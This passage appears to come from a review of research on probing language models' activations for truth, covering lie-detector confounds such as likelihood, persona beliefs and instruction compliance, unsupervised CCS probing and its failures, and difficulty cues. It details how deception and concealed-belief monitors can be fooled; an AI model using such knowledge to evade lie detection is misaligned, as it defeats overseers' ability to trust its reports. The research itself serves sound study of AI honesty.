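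This argument is strongest for properties of the statement itself. How probable a statement is, or whether it obeys an instruction, depends on the surrounding text. Oxygen has the symbol O regardless of the prompt, so researchers can write prompts that make this true statement improbable or contrary to an instruction. They can therefore separate these features from truth using only statements whose labels are not in doubt.

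### Probable text

A language model's activations should carry information about how probable a text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured how closely probability correlates with truth in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation between truth and a sentence's log probability was 0.85 for sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and 0.95 for sentences giving the English meaning of a Spanish word. A probe trained only on these sentences could learn to detect probability and appear to detect truth.

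Adding "not" reversed the relation between truth and probability, giving correlations of −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 texts that varied in probability but made no factual claims. Each was a model-written passage, such as part of a market report or a programming question, that ended with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings did well on the Spanish words, but worse than chance on datasets where false statements tended to be more probable than true ones. Since probes trained on true and false statements could succeed on such datasets, the models must represent something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

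Marks and Tegmark got a less clear result when they shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words along a probe's direction and measured how far its answers moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". A direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations moved the answers 85 per cent of the way to those for true statements. The direction learned from the control set, which had no truth labels, moved them 70 per cent of the way. Showing that a direction affects a model's true-or-false answers therefore doesn't rule out that it represents likelihood rather than truth, at least on sentences where the two are so closely correlated.

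Marks and Tegmark studied models that are now old, and they deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements. As they acknowledge, this meant they could not separate truth from common belief. They also set aside cases where a model gives a wrong answer because someone asked for one. Such cases matter much more in chat models.

### Replies in character

A chat model can follow or break an instruction, and speak as itself or as a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes confuse either distinction with truth. They put 1,486 yes-or-no questions to three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as an "anti-factual" persona whose beliefs contradict the facts, for a total of 8,916 responses.

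The researchers used 15 personas: five from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character but didn't dictate its answers. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the model replied as the assistant that the landing was real. With the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", it replied that the government had filmed the landing on a secret Hollywood set. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave a correct answer as the assistant and a clearly wrong one as the persona.

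In this form, every true response follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both responses after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written both in character. The prompt then no longer predicts the label. But the true response is now out of character, so it should be less probable than the false one.

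They tested nine linear probes based on earlier work, which differed mainly in their training data, and a new one of their own. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
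| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
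| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when each response kept its own prompt, but some scored much lower under the shared prompt. The follow-up question probe fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. For this probe, the researchers ask the model "Did you lie?" after each response and read the activations at its yes or no answer.

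Inserting a response that the model would not have written in that context might have disrupted the probes. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both responses after the assistant prompt instead. The follow-up-question probe then scored 0.991, so inserted text cannot by itself explain its failure. The probe may have failed because the model answered the follow-up question in character, and a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real is lying from his own point of view.

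The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, as the two-feature account would predict. The prompt did not predict the label in this probe's training data, so training did not push the probe to rely on the prompt.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

The shared persona prompt makes several features conflict with truth at once, so Von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller tests, each aimed at one feature.

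The likelihood test is a quiz whose scoring rule rewards wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of which were answered wrongly, the model is given a new question, such as whether 11 is a prime number. In all 100 pairs of right and wrong answers, the wrong answer was more probable. Five of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.75 on Llama, so likelihood may have affected those five. Three others scored at least 0.98. However, the quiz prompt also states the correct answer to each question, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches it.

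In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction. On Llama, only the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored below chance. Results varied greatly between models. The probe trained on factual statements as chat replies scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The replies in this test follow a fixed template, which may be why a probe tends to rank nearly all of them correctly or nearly all of them backwards.

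#### A right answer in the wrong brackets

The compliance test had the most striking results. In one example, the prompt demands a single integer in square brackets and asks for 7 + 6. The researchers compare the probe's scores for two replies:

| Reply | Correct? | Follows the format? | Score if a = 1 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (13) | yes | no | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| [11] | no | yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |

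The last column applies the earlier formula, with compliance as F. A probe that weights compliance more heavily than truth ranks the wrong sum first. Other items require round brackets, so [13] is correct but breaks the rule. Bracket shape therefore doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

If a model answers 7 + 6 with "(13)" and such a probe classifies the reply as false, the classification results from the type of brackets the model used. The mismatch between the answer and the probe reading therefore doesn't show that the model represents 7 + 6 = 13 as untrue.

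On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on this test. The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.956, but its direction is inverted. It scored 0.196 on the persona responses with their own prompts and 0.000 on the persona-belief test. It probably succeeds here by making the same error in reverse, giving a high score for breaking the rule.

Poor transfer from facts to arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for these results, since it would usually bring scores close to 0.5 rather than 0.03. Likelihood does not fully explain them either. A reply in the wrong format is presumably less probable, but two of the probes scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and only 0.105 and 0.141 on compliance.

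The pattern was less uniform in the other models. On Gemma 3, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and on Gemma 4 only four did. Compliance seems to be a common confound, but the same training data can produce a probe that is very sensitive to it in one model and barely sensitive in another. Researchers can't assume a probe avoids the confound because a probe trained the same way avoided it on a different model.

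### Whose belief the probe reads

Calling 0.328 a failure assumes that the probe should track the facts rather than the conspiracy theorist's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a reply that contradicts the model's *default belief*, the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Such a reply counts as a lie even if it matches what the character would believe. To measure the default belief, they sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and discarded questions the assistant got wrong.

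They chose this definition for safety reasons. They accept that role-play isn't a clear case of deception, but a user who reads a false claim about vaccines or the Moon landing receives the same misinformation whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

A different definition of lying would change which gaps count. Half of the 8,916 responses come from the personas. All 4,458 of these are lies under the default-belief definition, but none would be if a lie were a reply that contradicts the active character's beliefs. The AUROCs would change too, because every persona in the dataset disagrees with the assistant on every question it answers. A score of 0.328 for tracking the assistant's belief is therefore 0.672 for tracking the persona's, and the new probe's 0.976 would become 0.024.

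The dataset can't separate the assistant's belief from truth either, because the researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. A probe that reads "what the assistant would say" would do just as well as one that reads truth. Levinstein and Herrmann anticipated this by including the beliefs of a particular person, here the assistant, in their list.

#### Whether a role changes the model's assessment

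*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a model that plays a character also comes to represent that character's beliefs as true. For 15 historical personas, including Darwin, it compares false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

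The readings are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the readings for falsehoods the persona would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements that people of the persona's era also accepted. Prompting also changed the model's answers but had little effect on its representation of truth.

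Other kinds of training had larger effects. More intensive character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model then defended the persona's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more widely. In Llama, such training raised the readings for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. A researcher who measured the model's default belief before training like this could therefore mistake a changed belief for a concealed one.

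Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They trained the probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements, which von Klinski and colleagues also used to train two of the probes that did badly on the compliance test. The behavioural tests provide some independent evidence that the probes track belief, but the relationship is weak. The model defended about 27 per cent of statements whose reading was one standard deviation above average, and about 7 per cent of those one standard deviation below.

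Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, whereas von Klinski and colleagues used replies that the models had written in character. A model might treat someone else's claim differently from its own, although Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results when they moved the statements into the model's reply.

A model might also represent both answers at once. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, an operator's correct meaning might be addition, which gives 5 for 3 and 2, and its incorrect meaning subtraction, which gives 1. Some agents usually used the correct meanings and others the incorrect ones.

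One probe could recover the correct result at least 91 per cent of the time, and another could recover the incorrect result at least 79 per cent of the time, whichever agent was writing. Control probes for an unrelated operation were right less than 48 per cent of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both results and then picks the one that suits the agent. In such a model, probes could find the result that the model didn't state, whether its answer was right or wrong. The experiment used a four-layer model, so it shows that this arrangement is possible, not that current chat models use it.

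### Training on answers that break instructions

If probes learn compliance because it accompanies truth in their training data, adding examples where the compliant answer is false should help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of the data paired questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both answers, labelling "Yes" as true and "No" as false. The models assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability shared between the two answers to the wrong but obedient one, so the false answer in these examples was also the more likely one.

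In the earlier formula, the ordinary examples require a + b to be positive and the new ones require a − b to be positive. A probe can satisfy both only if it gives truth more weight than the other feature.

On Llama, the new probe scored between 0.976 and 1.000 on all five evaluations. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because they designed its training data to separate these features from truth. The persona results are more informative, since the training data contained no personas. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers started from the probe trained on plain factual statements and altered one thing at a time:

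| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements as chat replies, read at the same marker | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With questions that demand a wrong answer added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The added questions almost entirely fixed the compliance problem. But most of the improvement under the shared persona prompt came from reading the activations at a different token, so the original probe's poor score under that prompt did not come mainly from confusing truth with compliance.

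The new probe also did well on the other models, with average scores of at least 0.900. On Gemma 3, however, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt did better under the shared persona prompt, scoring 0.934 compared with 0.900 for the new one. Fictional characters were the hardest, and the new probe scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. All these figures are AUROCs, so they would not show whether the best threshold shifts from one persona to another.

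#### Confounds that the tests miss

A probe can pass several tests and still fail another, as the follow-up-question probe on Gemma 4 did. It scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, and it separated the persona responses perfectly when each had its own prompt. But it scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they have not identified. If this probe reads the answer the model gives in character to "Did you lie?", it may be tracking the active persona's beliefs. The Nora example was supposed to detect this. But a prompt that includes a single private belief about multiplication and explicitly allows either answer might not make the model adopt a point of view as fully as "You are a staunch flat-earther" does.

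Long conversations can also change how a probe ranks answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, the probe ranked the non-factual answers higher.

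To correct this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues added questions that demand a wrong answer. They then tested the improved probe on role-play conversations, including one in which the model gradually describes itself as a god. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but on questions related to the conversation, it came to rank non-factual answers above factual ones.

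The experiment shows that a probe can pass a check on general-knowledge questions in the middle of a conversation and still give inverted readings on the subject of that conversation. It can't show whether the model's assessment changed or the probe was at fault.

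## Probes trained without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn common belief instead of truth, and one response is to train it without labels. Burns and colleagues were concerned about models that repeat human misconceptions, or that learn to write falsehoods human raters can't detect. Labels written by the same people could carry the same errors into a probe. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that training without labels might also help separate what a model knows from what it represents humans as knowing. It also lets researchers use statements whose truth is disputed or unknown.

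### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), replaces the labels with a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
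3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this normalization, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the answer word itself.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), by minimising the loss below.
5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and take the answer to be yes if the result is above 0.5.

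The loss for one pair is

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires at least one probability to be close to zero. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency loss is (−0.1)², or 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04:

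| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers at the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50 per cent. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using conjunctions. However, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that researchers usually train the probe without labels but evaluate it with them.

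The confidence loss also distorts the probabilities. If a model were 60 per cent sure that cats are mammals, readings of 0.6 for that statement and 0.4 for its negation would give a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a loss of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the readings towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS can at best show which statements a model accepts, not how strongly it accepts them. A confident CCS reading that contradicts a confident answer is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden belief than it looks.

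### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using plain sentences about science and companies paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The table shows three of them:

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Average reading, affirmative | Average reading, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
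| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

About half the sentences of each kind were true, so a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 on both kinds. The probes at layers 56 and 60 had instead learned which sentence contained a negation. The probe at layer 52 had learned some other feature that was also unrelated to truth.

Normalization was supposed to prevent this. After step 3, a linear probe gives both kinds of sentence the same average score before the sigmoid, so it could hardly produce averages of 0.99 and 0.01. But these three probes were small neural networks with 100 hidden units, which can use differences other than the average. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other versions they tried and accept that a better normalization might hide the negation.

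Their second objection would still hold after such a fix. If a statement has probability 0.3 of being "true and commonly believed", it has probability 0.7 of being "false or not commonly believed". These probabilities add up to 1, as they would with any other property in place of "commonly believed". A probe that assigns the first probability to the affirmative sentence and the second to the negated one therefore satisfies the consistency condition perfectly.

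A probe that detects only whether a statement is commonly believed would usually satisfy the loss too, because negating the statement also reverses that reading. Researchers dropped the labels hoping to avoid such a probe, but the loss does not exclude it.

### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends to every possible feature. By their first theorem, for any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, there is a probe whose outputs match that sorting and whose loss is zero. The proof sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, where h is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

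The second theorem, which covers probes that give intermediate probabilities, states that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. The change replaces p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This only flips the sign of the quantity squared in the consistency loss, so that loss stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss that also accepts probabilities close to 1, and the change leaves it the same too. Under the original loss, swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) also reverses the answer without changing the loss, as in the first two rows of the loss table.

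The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear one exists. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can learn a feature only if the activations contain it in a suitable form, and which feature it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The most prominent feature could be knowledge. But the loss gives no reason to expect this, whereas training with labels penalises features that don't match them.

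### Banana, Shed and Alice

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 probes, each starting from different random weights.

The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50 per cent, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy. Other label-free methods failed in the same way.

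The result is puzzling at first, because the added word is the same in both texts of a pair and so ought to cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "'positive' with 'Banana', or 'negative' with 'Shed'". In this invented example, one number in the activation is 1 when that combination is present and 0 otherwise:

| Added word | Value after "positive" | Value after "negative" | Values after normalization |
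|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

The average in each column is 0.5, so normalization subtracts 0.5 from every value. Each pair then has two opposite values, which is what the loss rewards. The order of the two values depends only on the added word.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion of each one, which was randomly positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, so they needn't have found a representation of her beliefs.

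In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt said that Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on company texts while doing well on other topics.

The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model. Its probes followed Alice's explicit opinion only after the prompt had repeated it several times, and her anti-capitalism had no visible effect on their accuracy. All these models are now old, but the difference matters because today's chat models are also instruction-tuned.

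### Evidence in favour of the method

Burns and colleagues' probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over ten datasets, against a ceiling of 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, which included topic classification and common-sense reasoning. An arbitrary feature wouldn't be this accurate or transfer this well, so something related to correct answers was often prominent enough in these models to find without labels.

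Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The activations seem to have kept right answers that the output lost. The unfamiliar format may have disrupted the output, rather than the false content, since they noticed similar behaviour when the added questions had correct answers.

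CCS's success may owe little to its consistency rule. Burns and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. This method averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more items than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Most of the accuracy seems to come from using paired texts, because the answer to the question is one of the main differences between them.

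### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues' repair, cluster normalization, sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations and applies step 3 within each group. In the Banana example, the average within the "Banana" group is 1 after "positive" and 0 after "negative", so subtracting it leaves only zeros and the distracting feature disappears. These are their accuracies for Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
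|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy. The original problem was also milder on Mistral-7B. The unrepaired probes still classified the reviews badly there, but only a few of them followed Alice.

But the results still depended on the prompt after cluster normalization. On a set of true and false claims, CCS averaged 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalization changed each average by at most a point. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 under both prompts. CCS may be detecting the knowledge of a simulated professor, and cluster normalization can't separate this from the model's own knowledge.

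Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced CCS's training with a direct calculation that returns a ranked list of candidate directions. The calculation gives the same result every time, whereas CCS's results can depend heavily on its starting weights. On Llama-2-7b, CCS scored 99 per cent on statements about cities in every run, but from 49 to 90 per cent on one set of inference questions.

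The ranked list also helps researchers diagnose failures. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, the top direction was no better than guessing. It separated pleasant events, such as smiling at a queue-jumper, from unpleasant ones, such as confronting him. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who sees several strong candidates can tell that the pairs differ in more than truth, but choosing the right candidate still took labels.

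Burns has argued that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs could satisfy the consistency rule.

### Tests on newer models

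In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and related methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (2024). They added distractions to solutions of school mathematics problems. Adding a statement that a character agreed with the solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the view that the methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent.

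Some distracting features occurred naturally in the data. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. Some of these methods use the model's output instead of its activations, so the stated answer can also follow the wrong feature.

Two other weaknesses bear directly on the search for hidden beliefs:

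- *Unbalanced data.* If every "Yes" text in the training set is true, then subtracting the "Yes" average can remove the signal for truth as well. CCS did much worse on the mathematics problems when every training solution was correct. Surprisingly, it did not suffer when every solution was wrong.
- *Questions without a factual answer.* The methods were about as confident on normative political claims as on mathematics. A firm reading therefore doesn't show that the model has a settled view.

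Combining several label-free probes, or adding easy labelled examples, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues used base models, so their results don't show whether T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance extends to current chat models.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a more accurate label-free method, which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77 per cent on the same kind of mathematics problem and 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, compared with 67 and 63 per cent for CCS at its best layer. So when CCS disagrees with a model's answer to a TruthfulQA question, the probe is often wrong.

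### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a model classifies every film review correctly, and a CCS probe has learned Alice's randomly chosen opinions. The probe's readings will differ from the model's answers on about half the reviews. A researcher who didn't know what the probe had learned could conclude that the model secretly considers many glowing reviews negative. If a probe does track truth but the researcher confuses the reading that means "true" with the one that means "false", the probe will appear to disagree with a truthful model on every item.

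Labelled test questions would expose both mistakes. But researchers most want a label-free probe for questions that nobody can answer, and Canavan and colleagues warn that it can fail on these without anyone noticing. If only a CCS probe contradicts the model's stated answer, that is therefore weak evidence of a hidden belief, usually weaker than a contradiction from a supervised probe that has passed tests on similar material. The evidence is stronger if CCS probes trained from different starting weights agree, and if the reading stays the same when an irrelevant word or someone else's opinion is added to the prompt.

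## Item difficulty and cues in the text

Some questions are harder for a model than others, and the wording often indicates which ones. This can lead a probe to disagree with the model's stated answer. Hard questions make both the probe and the stated answer less reliable, so the two differ more often. A probe can also learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and then classify an answer as false from the question alone. When a model writes freely, its wrong answers may be shorter or less complete than its right ones, so a probe can learn to detect length or completeness instead of falsehood.

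### A false contrast between two topics

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model conceals what it represents about a politically sensitive topic, and asks it 1,000 questions about that topic and 1,000 about a neutral one. The probe and the stated answer disagree on 24 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12 per cent of the neutral ones, which looks like concealment.

But suppose disagreement depends only on difficulty, and occurs on 8 per cent of easy questions and 28 per cent of hard ones, whatever the topic. If the two readings err independently, error rates of about 4 per cent each would produce the first figure, and about 17 per cent each would produce the second. The topics then differ only because 80 per cent of the sensitive questions are hard, compared with 20 per cent of the neutral ones:

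| Topic | Disagreements on hard questions | Disagreements on easy questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 224 of 800 (28%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Neutral | 56 of 200 (28%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The gap disappears if the researcher stratifies the data, which means comparing the topics separately on hard and easy questions. It also disappears if the researcher matches the topics on difficulty. With 200 hard and 200 easy questions drawn from each topic, both topics should produce 72 disagreements in 400, or 18 per cent. If the model were concealing something about the sensitive topic, a gap would normally remain among the hard questions, the easy ones or both.

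This only works if the researcher measures difficulty for the model, and human ratings are a poor substitute. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 mathematics competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained probes to predict how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, would solve each problem. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation between the predicted difficulty and the students' scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did. Two topics matched on human difficulty could therefore differ in difficulty for the model.

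Matching on the model's own success rate has a different risk. If the model deliberately gives false answers about the sensitive topic, its success rate there falls, and the researcher would match those answers with honest mistakes. To avoid this, the researcher needs to estimate difficulty in a setting where the model has no incentive to answer falsely.

### Statements that take more steps to check

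Difficulty can also make a probe fail in a way that looks like poor transfer. Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of true and false statements that require different numbers of steps to check:

| Task | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | one negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
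| F3 | a count over two cities | exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | a count over five cities | exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

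In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on F0 worked well on F1, F2 and F3, but much worse on F4 and F5. F3 may have been easy because the model can settle it by checking two facts, without counting. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4. A probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the longer counts. The arithmetic tasks followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on A1 did worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and one trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. Poulis and colleagues found the same limit on the harder factual tasks in all four models they tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

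Like those of other probes that transfer badly, the F3 probe's readings would often differ from the answers of a model that counted correctly, but here the differences would be concentrated in the claims that are hardest to check.

Poulis and colleagues warn that their harder statements are also longer, so they can't rule out an effect of length. One of their experiments suggests that length is not the main cause. They trained and tested probes on lists of two, three, four and five cities, and the AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Nearly all of the drop came between two cities and three, although the statements kept getting longer after that.

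They argue from the 0.82 that the model can do the task, but they did not check its answers, and a model that often miscounted could also produce a partial signal like this. If the model did often miscount, its stated answers would also be unreliable, and disagreements on F4 would come from errors in both the probe readings and the answers.

### Predicting failure from the question

Many probes learn to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. When such a probe classifies an answer as wrong, its output conflicts with what the model has just stated, but that output may depend only on the question.

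Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of geography questions correctly and 30 per cent of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic, and classifies every geography answer as right and every history answer as wrong, will be right 75 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.75. It will also contradict every history answer the model gives, including the correct ones. Its AUROC on the history questions alone will be 0.5.

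Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe a model that is weak on history but has knowledge about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that relied on the topic would wrongly indicate that the model lacked this knowledge.

To measure how much a probe could gain from cues in the question's text, researchers used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge. The encoder turned each question into a vector, which a classifier used to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations or answers, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Part of the reason is that some types of question are easier than others. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, Llama answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly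 but only 40 per cent of those with a numerical answer.

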